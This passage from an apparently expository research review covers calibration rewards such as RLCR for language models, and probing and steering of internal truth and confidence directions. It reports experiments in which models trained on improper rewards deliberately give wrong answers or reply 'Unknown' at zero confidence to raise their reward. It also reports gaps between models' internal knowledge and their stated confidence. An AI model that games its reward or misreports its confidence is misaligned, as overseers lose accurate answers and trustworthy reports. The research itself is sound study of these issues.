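Most of these experiments use the reward from Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR ("reinforcement learning with calibration rewards"). The model earns one point if the grader accepts its answer and zero otherwise, and in both cases it loses points equal to the Brier loss on its stated confidence.

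### When a wrong answer pays

The Brier loss alone would reward a model for answering with nonsense at a confidence of 0, so RLCR adds a bonus point to prevent this. Suppose the model's best guess has a 0.6 chance of being accepted, and the model reports that confidence honestly. On average, the guess scores −0.24 under the Brier loss alone and 0.36 with the bonus, while a deliberate error at a confidence of 0 scores 0 in both cases.

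Damani and colleagues prove that, whatever the value of p, honest confidence pays best and the answer likeliest to be accepted earns the most. The first part needs only a proper rule. The second depends on the size of the bonus. At a stated confidence of 0.1, the Brier loss is 0.81 if the answer is accepted and 0.01 if it is rejected, so the Brier term alone favours rejection by 0.80. The bonus has to cover that gap. If λ is the bonus and S the loss, the condition is

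S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p,

because the expected reward of an honest report rises with p at a rate of λ minus this gap. For the Brier score the gap is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of one point is enough. For the log score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which is 2.2 at p = 0.1 and 6.9 at p = 0.001 and has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus covers it everywhere.

The theorem identifies the best response but doesn't show that training will find it. Its proof assumes only what Damani and colleagues call an "arbitrary binary correctness signal", so the theorem holds whether or not that signal matches the truth.

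### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included only one, and a third included neither, so the model often had reason to be uncertain. They marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

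They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions that kept both paragraphs, and on six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and mathematics. The table gives the expected calibration error and AUROC, a measure of *discrimination*. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that always states the same confidence gets 0.5.

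| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA discrimination | New tasks: accuracy | New tasks: calibration error | New tasks: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model can achieve much of the fall in calibration error by being uniformly less confident. On HotpotQA, a constant confidence of 0.62 would have had a Brier loss of 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR and 0.37 for the correctness-only model. On the new tasks, a constant confidence of 0.56 would have had an average Brier loss of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for RLCR.

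Discrimination is better evidence, because giving every answer the same confidence cannot raise it. The trained model had learned something about which of its answers would be marked wrong, and this carried over to subjects on which it had received no feedback. It wasn't merely detecting missing paragraphs, because the HotpotQA test questions included both relevant paragraphs and the trivia questions included none. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers would be marked correct. It did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with a discrimination of 0.66, but fell to 0.58 on the new tasks.

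The correctness-only model had not been trained to state a confidence, so the researchers had to add a sentence to its output to obtain one. To test whether this explained the difference in calibration, they prompted the model to analyse its own uncertainty first, which lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the same analysis from the RLCR model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the written analysis for a little of it.

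A second RLCR run, on 15,000 mathematics problems, transferred less well. On non-mathematical tasks, discrimination rose from 0.53 before training to 0.60, and calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.25.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidences were consistent across answers. They sampled many answers to the same question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up these averages. Only one of the answers can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered near 1. On the new datasets they exceeded 1, though by less than the correctness-only model's did. For example, a model whose total exceeds 1 might give 0.7 to "St. Louis" in one attempt and 0.7 to "Chicago" in another. If the confidences are meant as probabilities of truth, they don't consistently reflect the fact that incompatible answers can't both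 be true.

### Models that answer wrongly on purpose

Tan and colleagues looked for deliberate errors by training three small models with a range of rewards, only some of which satisfy the theorem's condition. The next table shows the average reward a model would get for giving its best guess with an honest confidence. In every row, a deliberate error with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, so a negative entry means that the error gets a higher reward than the best guess.

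| Reward | Best guess has p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss alone | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss (RLCR) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Correctness minus log loss | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.30 |

With the doubled Brier loss, a model should give up on any question where its chance of answering correctly is below 0.5, while with the log loss the threshold is about 0.65.

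Tan and colleagues ran their fullest experiments on Qwen2.5-3B. They used two math datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, along with HotpotQA and their own version of it with two paragraphs removed at random. These are the accuracies after training on some of the datasets, sorted by difficulty.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Altered HotpotQA, easy | Altered HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
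| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier loss alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

With the Brier loss as the whole reward, the model almost entirely stopped giving right answers. With the doubled Brier loss on altered HotpotQA, it lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected if it stops trying on questions it is unlikely to get right. It lost almost no accuracy with RLCR's reward or with a log loss weighted at about 0.19, a weight small enough for the bonus for a right answer to exceed the added loss at any confidence above 1/203.

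The results don't always match the theory. On hard BigMath problems the model was right only a third of the time, so under the doubled Brier loss it should have abandoned many of them, but its accuracy barely changed. On DeepMath it abandoned everything, including problems it could have solved. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already tries. If giving up never appears among the sampled responses, its higher reward has no effect, and if it appears early and often, it may displace attempts that would have earned a higher reward. Tan and colleagues leave it to future work to determine when the behaviour appears.

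Tan and colleagues report that towards the end of training the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. To do this for every question, the model needs to learn only that this one reply is never accepted, so the total collapse does not show that it can tell wrong answers from right ones. Replying "Unknown" mainly to hard questions is more demanding, because the model has to estimate its chance of being marked right before it answers.

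A person who replied "Unknown" to a question about the 1904 Olympics wouldn't have said anything untrue about them. But the grader marks "Unknown" 0, just as it marks "Chicago" 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two answers. The category of answers that the model exploited in this experiment therefore included more than false ones.

### Correctness-only rewards and overconfidence

RLCR's advantage partly reflects how badly the correctness-only reward does, since that reward does nothing to discourage a model from being certain of everything.

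Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a correctness-only reward and tested it during training on problems from a 2024 competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of the calibration error that counts only cases where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model had become better at mathematics. They point out that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single accepted response, and it may then be just as certain on unfamiliar problems.

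A correctness-only reward can appear to improve calibration on the training task. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already high. On new tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose. Tan and colleagues found the same bias towards overconfidence. They compared rewards that all satisfy at least a weak form of the theorem's condition, and the correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident models.

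### Less favourable results for RLCR

When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration improved, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. They attribute this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. If an overconfident model tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, training that makes right answers more common also raises its average confidence. Training that lowers its average confidence makes its confident responses less common, and those are more often right. Damani and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, since it describes the best final response rather than how training reaches it.

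Ma and colleagues' remedy is to give the confidence its own reward, which adjusts only the part of the response where the model states it. They compare the confidence with both the single verdict and the share of the model's attempts at the question that were accepted. This share, a soft label, varies less than a single verdict. Across five sets of mathematics problems, their model's accuracy was 4.3% higher than RLCR's.

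In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) reran RLCR on three models that they trained on mathematics. RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics by 0.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows their results on non-mathematical tasks.

| Model | Calibration error: before training | Correctness-only | RLCR | Discrimination: before training | Correctness-only | RLCR |
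|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Llama-8B | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

RLCR lowered the calibration error each time, but the trained models were barely better than the original ones at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. On new tasks, RLCR seems mostly to have lowered the models' confidence while preserving their ability to discriminate between right and wrong answers, which correctness-only training reduced. This is weaker evidence that the models learned a new general category than Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA results, where discrimination on new tasks rose from 0.54 to 0.68. Both Ma and colleagues and Lee and Lee were promoting rival methods, so they may have tuned RLCR less carefully than its inventors did.

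In another attempt, a reward similar to RLCR's had almost no effect. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tried several configurations of it on Qwen3-14B, using trivia questions and 32 responses per question. In their longest run, of 437 steps, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Xi and colleagues caution that they had only "lightly tuned" these runs, so the results show only that calibration wasn't easy to achieve in their setting.

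A possible explanation is that the optimiser compares responses with one another, so it can favour a lower confidence only if some responses state one. If all 32 give a confidence of about 0.92, the Brier term hardly distinguishes between them. The run therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the relevant information. Xi and colleagues also trained the base version of the model to imitate responses in which they had replaced the stated confidence with an estimate read from the original model's hidden states. The trained model's calibration error on trivia was 0.024, compared with 0.178 for the original model.

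Even that method did not lower models' confidence in one kind of mistake. Xi and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question with the options in several orders, and when a model chose the same wrong answer in every order, its stated confidence stayed high. A model can learn to report uncertainty that it has some internal basis for, but it had no such basis for uncertainty about a settled misconception.

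### Agents that predict their own failure

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an *agent*, a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, to state at every step how likely its current attempt was to succeed. The reward included a Brier term that compared each estimate with the final result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and the tasks were text-based household chores, text adventure games and shopping in a simulated online store.

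In the first experiments, the model trained on recordings of an untrained agent. Its discrimination between steps from successful and failed attempts rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on chores, 0.58 to 0.72 on games and 0.46 to 0.85 on shopping. However, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, because an agent that is still working at a late step has usually gone wrong. Hathidara then removed whatever these two quantities could explain. The trained model's discrimination fell to 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's was close to 0.5 on all three. Some of the trained model's skill therefore did not come from step number or output length.

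For telling success from failure, it mattered that the reward compared confidence with an outcome, but the choice of scoring rule made little difference. On the shopping tasks, six different rewards for confidence gave a discrimination between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping margins of error, compared with 0.56 without any reward for confidence. One of the six was the unsquared distance between report and outcome, which isn't proper, but a model can exaggerate and still put its attempts in the right order.

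Hathidara also trained agents on their own attempts at household chores. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without loss of task success. Discrimination in the first three steps improved by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for an agent trained only to state its confidence in the required format. Each version had a single training run, and every confidence reward also included a term that affected the spread of the reports, so the effect of the Brier score alone is unknown.

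From the first step, the trained agent's confidence predicted which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at separating failed from successful attempts at the same task. Its confidence therefore mainly reflected how hard the task was for it. A model that answers questions could likewise discriminate well by lowering its confidence on obscure questions, whatever it wrote, without distinguishing a true answer from a false one to the same question.

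### False or marked wrong

In the better results, the models plausibly use a fairly general category of answers that "will be marked wrong". A model trained with RLCR on questions with supporting paragraphs gave confidences that also separated accepted from rejected answers in arithmetic and trivia. On Tan and colleagues' altered HotpotQA questions, a model gave up most often where it was least likely to succeed. Models that had only memorised verdicts on particular questions would probably not produce either result.

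The category isn't tied to one grading program, either. Damani and colleagues trained their model against an exact string matcher, but in the tests Math-Verify graded its mathematics and a Llama model judged its answers on trivia, science and common sense. Lowering confidence in answers with several possible spellings, for example, would have helped with the matcher but been of little use with the Llama model.

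But all these graders compare an answer with a reference, so the tests measure what training rewarded. A model that predicted agreement with reference answers would pass them just as well as one that predicted truth. The consistency check can't distinguish these models either, because two incompatible answers can't both match the reference, just as they can't both be true. Tan and colleagues list a related limitation, which is that a model's confidence may come to reflect grading errors.

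Good experimental practice makes the two readings harder to tell apart. Damani and colleagues found that grading errors could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which Math-Verify grades almost perfectly. In Hathidara's simulated tasks, the program that reports success also defines it, so a successful attempt cannot be marked as a failure.

When graders make mistakes, average losses are too coarse to show whether a model is predicting the truth or the grader's verdicts. Suppose a grader misjudges 2% of answers. A model that reported 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every incorrect one would have a Brier loss of 0.02 on the grader's verdicts, while a model that predicted every verdict perfectly would have a loss of 0. The RLCR model's loss on HotpotQA was 0.21, about ten times that difference.

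## What probes and interventions find inside models

A model's stated confidence can't show whether the model distinguishes true answers from answers that will be marked true, so researchers have also looked for the distinction in models' activations, using probes to read them and interventions to change them.

### How a probe works

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) started with 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes text in a series of 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers, called activations, for every token. They recorded the activations at each sentence's final full stop, by which point the model has processed all the words. For each layer, they used 1,116 sentences to fit 4,096 weights that make the weighted sum of the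 activations high for true sentences and low for false ones. They then tested the weights on the remaining 478 sentences.

If a layer produced only two numbers, every sentence would be a point on a sheet of paper. The probe's weights would define an arrow on that sheet, which researchers call a *truth direction*. A sentence's score would be how far its point lies along the arrow. The calculation is the same when a layer produces 4,096 numbers.

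The probe's AUROC for separating true from false sentences was close to 1 from layer 4 onwards. But a probe could achieve this by learning which cities go with which countries, so testing the same weights on other topics or other kinds of sentence is more informative.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether fitting thousands of probe weights would be enough to separate any two groups of sentences. They replaced a model's trained weights with random ones, and four kinds of probe then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on new sentences about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The separation therefore came from what the model had learned.

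### Finding two groups without labels

In 2022, Collin Burns and three colleagues tried to find truth in a model's activations without using any labels. They turned questions into pairs of opposite statements, only one of which could be true. Their probe gives a probability u to one statement and v to the other, and training minimises

(u + v − 1)² + min(u, v)².

The first term is zero when the probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. On its own, this term would allow the probe to output 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards 0.

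Suppose the probe gives 0.95 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 0.05 to "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". The loss is 0.05² = 0.0025, and swapping the two probabilities leaves it unchanged. The method can therefore sort statements into two opposed groups, but it can't determine which group is true. Someone has to supply that information, for example by checking a statement whose truth they already know. The Brier and log scores have the same symmetry between the labels 1 and 0, and so do the peer reports in Liu and Chen's method.

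Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, proves a similar result for a simpler method. The method takes pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracts one sentence's activations from the other's, and finds the direction along which these differences are largest overall. Swapping which sentence counts as true multiplies a difference by −1, but the method uses squared differences, so the direction stays the same and only its sign is unknown. The method still depends on some knowledge of truth, because whoever writes the pairs has to know that one sentence is true and the other false.

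### What happens when a sentence contains "not"

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark returned to labelled sentences and found that truth directions often carried over from one topic to another. Shifting a model's activations along such a direction could make it treat false statements as true. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that some earlier probes failed on negated sentences. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and two colleagues explained this failure with two directions. One tracks truth in both affirmative and negated sentences, while the other's relation to truth reverses when a sentence is negated.

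When Poulis and colleagues applied their city probe to negated sentences, its AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, where guessing would give 0.5, so it almost always scored the false sentence higher. A plausible reason is that "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both put Paris together with its actual country. A direction that tracks whether the names belong together would give both sentences a high score, but it would look like a truth detector if tested only on sentences without negation.

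Vicidomini found the same reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction that combined both kinds of sentence reached 0.954 on the negated ones.

He then applied his label-free method to a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs. *Cosine similarity* is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The direction the method found had a similarity of 0.959 with the one that reverses under negation, but only 0.157 with the one that tracks truth in both kinds of sentence. A method without labels can therefore find the wrong distinction as well as the wrong sign.

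In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the problem fades in the later layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along each of Bürger's directions. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, and the city probe also worked on negated sentences.

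Some models may never reach that stage. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics, including animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations, and tested them on negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They passed on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the earlier failures came from the models rather than the probes.

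The order of the models supports them, but the test was lenient because any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a pass. They also read only one layer per model. For the two Llama-3.1-8B models, this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced. Some of the failures might disappear at a later layer.

### How many directions truth takes up

Vicidomini also compared the single direction from his label-free method with an ordinary probe that uses labels. Both used the same layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the table gives their AUROCs on new pairs of affirmative sentences.

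| Sentences | Label-free direction | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs, many about obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from two different collections | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of the obscure facts. Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when a model knows less or when the sentences are more varied. But an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction. The gap in the table shows that the direction of largest difference isn't the one that best separates true from false, though it doesn't measure how many dimensions truth takes up.

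A more direct test is to add a second direction and see whether the score improves. On the well-known facts it didn't improve; the score was 0.938 with one direction and 0.931 with two. In this small model, one direction seems to be enough for affirmative sentences about well-known facts, and negation requires a second.

### Recalled facts and computed ones

Truth directions are most reliable when the model only has to recall facts. Poulis and colleagues also used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." To judge whether this is true, a model has to recall five facts and count. A probe fitted to such sentences had an AUROC of 0.82, but one fitted to two-city versions, which require no counting, had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city sentences.

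Arithmetic gave a similar result. Right and wrong sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, were easy to separate in later layers. With two or three operations they increasingly overlapped, and a probe fitted to two-operation sums scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones.

Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the model itself could judge these sentences. If it can't finish the calculation by the full stop, a probe won't find the result in its activations there, but the model might still judge the sentence correctly if it could write out its working.

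Their most striking positive result also involves sums. A probe fitted only to one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three sets of city sentences, one of which contained only negated sentences. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the probe must have scored at least 0.88 on the negated set. Knowing which country a city is in doesn't help with addition, so the model must represent something that correct sums and true city sentences share.

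The direction still depends on how the sentence is presented. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a city sentence, the best direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the sentence alone. Adding the question also improved transfer from one-operation sums to cities (0.96 to 1.0). A probe fitted to one prompt may therefore perform poorly on another, even if the model separates true from false in both.

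In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found less in common between subjects. They fitted separate directions to school science questions, a biology exam and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often have popular but false answers. In two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, every pair of directions had a cosine similarity between −0.15 and 0.15. In a third model, with 2 billion parameters, the directions partly overlapped. These models are small, so the results don't conflict with Bao and colleagues' finding that larger models are more consistent.

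### What the labels leave open

A probe depends on labels someone assigned, just as a score depends on an outcome someone recorded. For sentences about Paris and France, the labels are almost certainly right. But the true sentences are also ones most writers would agree with, and their last words are easy to predict from the words before. A probe might be detecting either of these properties instead of truth.

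Predictability alone doesn't explain why a probe fitted to sums also works on negated sentences. "The city of Paris is not in" gives a model little basis for predicting "Australia" over any other country, yet the probe still separated the true negations from the false ones.

Common belief is much harder to rule out, because the sentences and sums in these tests include few or no popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA does include them, and Armstrong and colleagues' direction for science questions didn't carry over to it, as one would expect if the direction tracked what people usually say. However, their direction fitted to fifty TruthfulQA questions identified the right answer 72% to 81% of the time in five models. The answer to which the model gave the highest probability was right only 29% to 40% of the time.

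Something in the activations distinguishes true answers from popular false ones, but with only fifty examples from the same collection, the difference could be a feature of the wording. For example, careful answers to trick questions may be more hedged than the misconceptions they correct, and a probe could separate the two by their hedging without representing whether either is true.

### Probes for a model's own answers

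Other probes predict whether a model's answer is correct, which is the claim that a calibration reward scores. Xi and colleagues trained one on answers to 10,000 trivia questions. The probe reads the model's activations after the model has finished reasoning and just before it states its answer. They tested it on four sets of 1,000 factual questions, with ten attempts per question. The results for Qwen3-14B were as follows.

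| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error of stated confidence | Calibration error of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe was trained only on TriviaQA questions, yet it stayed much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence on the other three sets. The model's activations therefore contained information about its likely errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect. Another language model supplied the labels, although Xi and colleagues checked 700 of them by hand.

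The information the probe detected was mostly about the question. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.65. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer. A student who knows she is bad at dates can predict that she will make mistakes in a history exam without being able to tell which of two dates is right, and the probe seems to detect something similar.

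In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence in Qwen2.5-7B. They measured accuracy by asking each question 50 times. A linear probe predicted this accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.80, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only how likely it was to answer correctly. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

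Miao and Ungar conclude from this that models contain information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state a confidence. The result doesn't quite establish that. It does show that the probes had little in common, since two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. But Miao and Ungar fitted the probes to activations from different prompts, and Poulis and colleagues' results suggest that changing the prompt can by itself turn a direction by nearly a right angle.

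In a comparison that used the same prompt for both, the directions overlapped slightly when the model only rated its confidence, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When a single response included both the solution and the confidence rating, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a related mismatch, in which a probe could detect that a model was working from corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence depended mainly on whether the output looked plausible.

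### Where stated confidence comes from

Researchers test what information a model uses by changing its activations and checking whether its output changes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test two explanations of stated confidence. A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might assess each answer while producing it and retrieve that assessment later.

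In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, received a trivia question followed by its own answer, a line break and a request for a confidence category such as "Almost certain". A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

Kumaran and colleagues first *steered* the model by adding a direction to its activations at a chosen position, or subtracting it. The direction was the average activations for high-confidence answers minus those for low-confidence ones. Steering at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering had no effect at the colon just before the answer or one token after the line break. Steering at the final colon, just before the model states its confidence, worked best in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that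 the model forms an assessment by the end of the answer and retrieves it later.

They then replaced the activations for the answer with averages from other questions. High confidence fell to the lowest category, presumably because the model could no longer assess its answer. Restoring the original activations only at the line break, while leaving those for the answer replaced, brought back part of the lost confidence.

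The activations at the line break might have carried only the content of the answer, so Kumaran and colleagues also swapped them between questions. The model's stated confidence fell when a question it had answered confidently received activations from one it had answered with low confidence, and rose when the swap was reversed. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no such directional effect.

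This is strong evidence that stated confidence draws on an internal assessment of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues also report that the assessment isn't just a copy of the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. But an assessment can determine a model's stated confidence without being a good predictor of whether the answer is true. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

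Xi and colleagues' probe could predict correctness just before the answer, but steering Gemma at that position didn't change its stated confidence. The models and tasks differ, and Xi and colleagues' models had already reasoned at length by then. Still, the information that best predicts an error isn't necessarily the information that produces the stated confidence.

### Does a model act on its confidence?

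Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The models' confidence in the first round predicted when they would abstain in the second, and its effect was about ten times that of the other factors the researchers considered, such as the question's topic.

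They also steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 of these questions. The model abstained less when they raised its confidence and more when they lowered it. However, they built the steering direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with questions where that preference was weak. This direction could push the model towards or away from the "abstain" option directly, so its effect on abstention is less surprising than it sounds.

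The researchers built the direction only from questions the model had answered correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in correctness. Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models after the researchers accounted for the probabilities the models gave to their answers, even though those probabilities were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The models' decisions seem to depend partly on something other than the best available evidence of correctness.

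### Reading a direction and using it

A probe can work well along a direction that has little influence on the model. Suppose a model has two activations. The first is 1 + n for true sentences and −1 + n for false ones, where n varies from sentence to sentence and is unrelated to truth. The second is always n. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which removes n and leaves 1 or −1. But true and false sentences differ only in the first activation, so making a false sentence resemble a true one requires changing only that activation.

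Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best direction for reading a concept is also the best for steering it, using three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a range of directions, from the simple difference between the averages of two groups to directions that correct for variation within each group. They kept the disturbance to unrelated text constant, so that no direction could steer better just by changing the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for reading differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Steering worked better with directions close to the simple difference.

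They also steered the models towards "unknown" on questions that the models had got wrong in all six attempts. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points when the wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points when the model gave the same wrong answer nearly every time. Xi and colleagues likewise found that stated confidence in consistent mistakes stayed high after training. In both experiments, the models' uncertainty reflected variation between answers, so consistent false answers mostly went undetected.

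### Before and after calibration training

Researchers could test whether a calibration reward gives a model a notion of true and false by fitting a probe before training and applying the same probe afterwards. No published study appears to have done this.

In the nearest comparison, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with Ma and colleagues' method, which gives stated confidence its own reward. They fitted separate probes to the original and trained models. Each probe used the activations just before the final answer to predict whether it would be right. The test used 145 competition mathematics problems, with four attempts at each.

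| Model | AUROC of probe | AUROC of best measure from the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 0.752 |
| After calibration training | 0.929 | 0.865 |

The original model's activations already separated right answers from wrong ones well, so a calibration reward isn't needed to create that distinction. The gap between the columns shrank with training, so training may have made the information easier to get from the model's output. In both rows, the best output measure was the probability the model assigned to the words of its response, rather than its stated confidence.

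The small rise in the probe's score is weak evidence of an internal change because the two probes read different layers, only the trained model had to state a confidence, and the models produced different answers. Sarfati and colleagues also warn that the questions used to fit the trained model's probe overlapped with its training data, so similar scores wouldn't show that the representation had stayed the same. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) points out that the two rewards in Ma and colleagues' method adjust the same weights, so training could have changed the activations anywhere in the response.

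Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting results fit the idea that training mainly affects what a model reports. In a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast events, stated confidence and a probe had almost the same AUROC, about 0.76, although the probe was better calibrated. In two other models without that training, the probes reached 0.77 and 0.78, compared with 0.67 and 0.69 for stated confidence. But because these are different models, the comparison can't show what training changed.

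### When a representation counts as a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating something inside a language model as a belief. It should be *accurate* on subjects where we expect the model to know the answers. It should be *coherent*, so that its values for related statements are consistent, and *uniform*, so that the same representation works across subjects. The model should also *use* it to produce its output.

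Truth directions are accurate for simple facts that a model can recall. The poor results for counting and longer sums might not violate the condition, since we may have no reason to expect a model to have computed those answers by the end of the sentence.

The evidence on coherence is mixed. In the larger models, probes fitted to affirmative sentences also work on negated ones, and Bao and colleagues' probes for Llama-3.1-8B carried over to sentences joined by "and" or "or". But an AUROC measures only whether true sentences score higher than false ones. Probabilistic coherence also requires the values for a sentence and its negation to add up to 1, and they may not, even when a probe has a perfect AUROC.

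Current models are furthest from meeting the uniformity condition. The transfer from sums to cities is evidence for a shared representation, but the direction changes with the prompt. In the smallest models, it changes almost completely between science questions and popular misconceptions. Larger models may do better, but most of these experiments used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

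Marks and Tegmark changed how a model treated a statement by shifting a truth direction, and Kumaran and colleagues changed stated confidence and abstention by shifting a confidence direction. Calibration training depends on a link between the two directions, because its reward acts on the model's stated confidence. Neither study shifted a direction fitted to true and false sentences and then measured whether the model's confidence in its own answers changed too.

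## Experiments in which reward and truth differ

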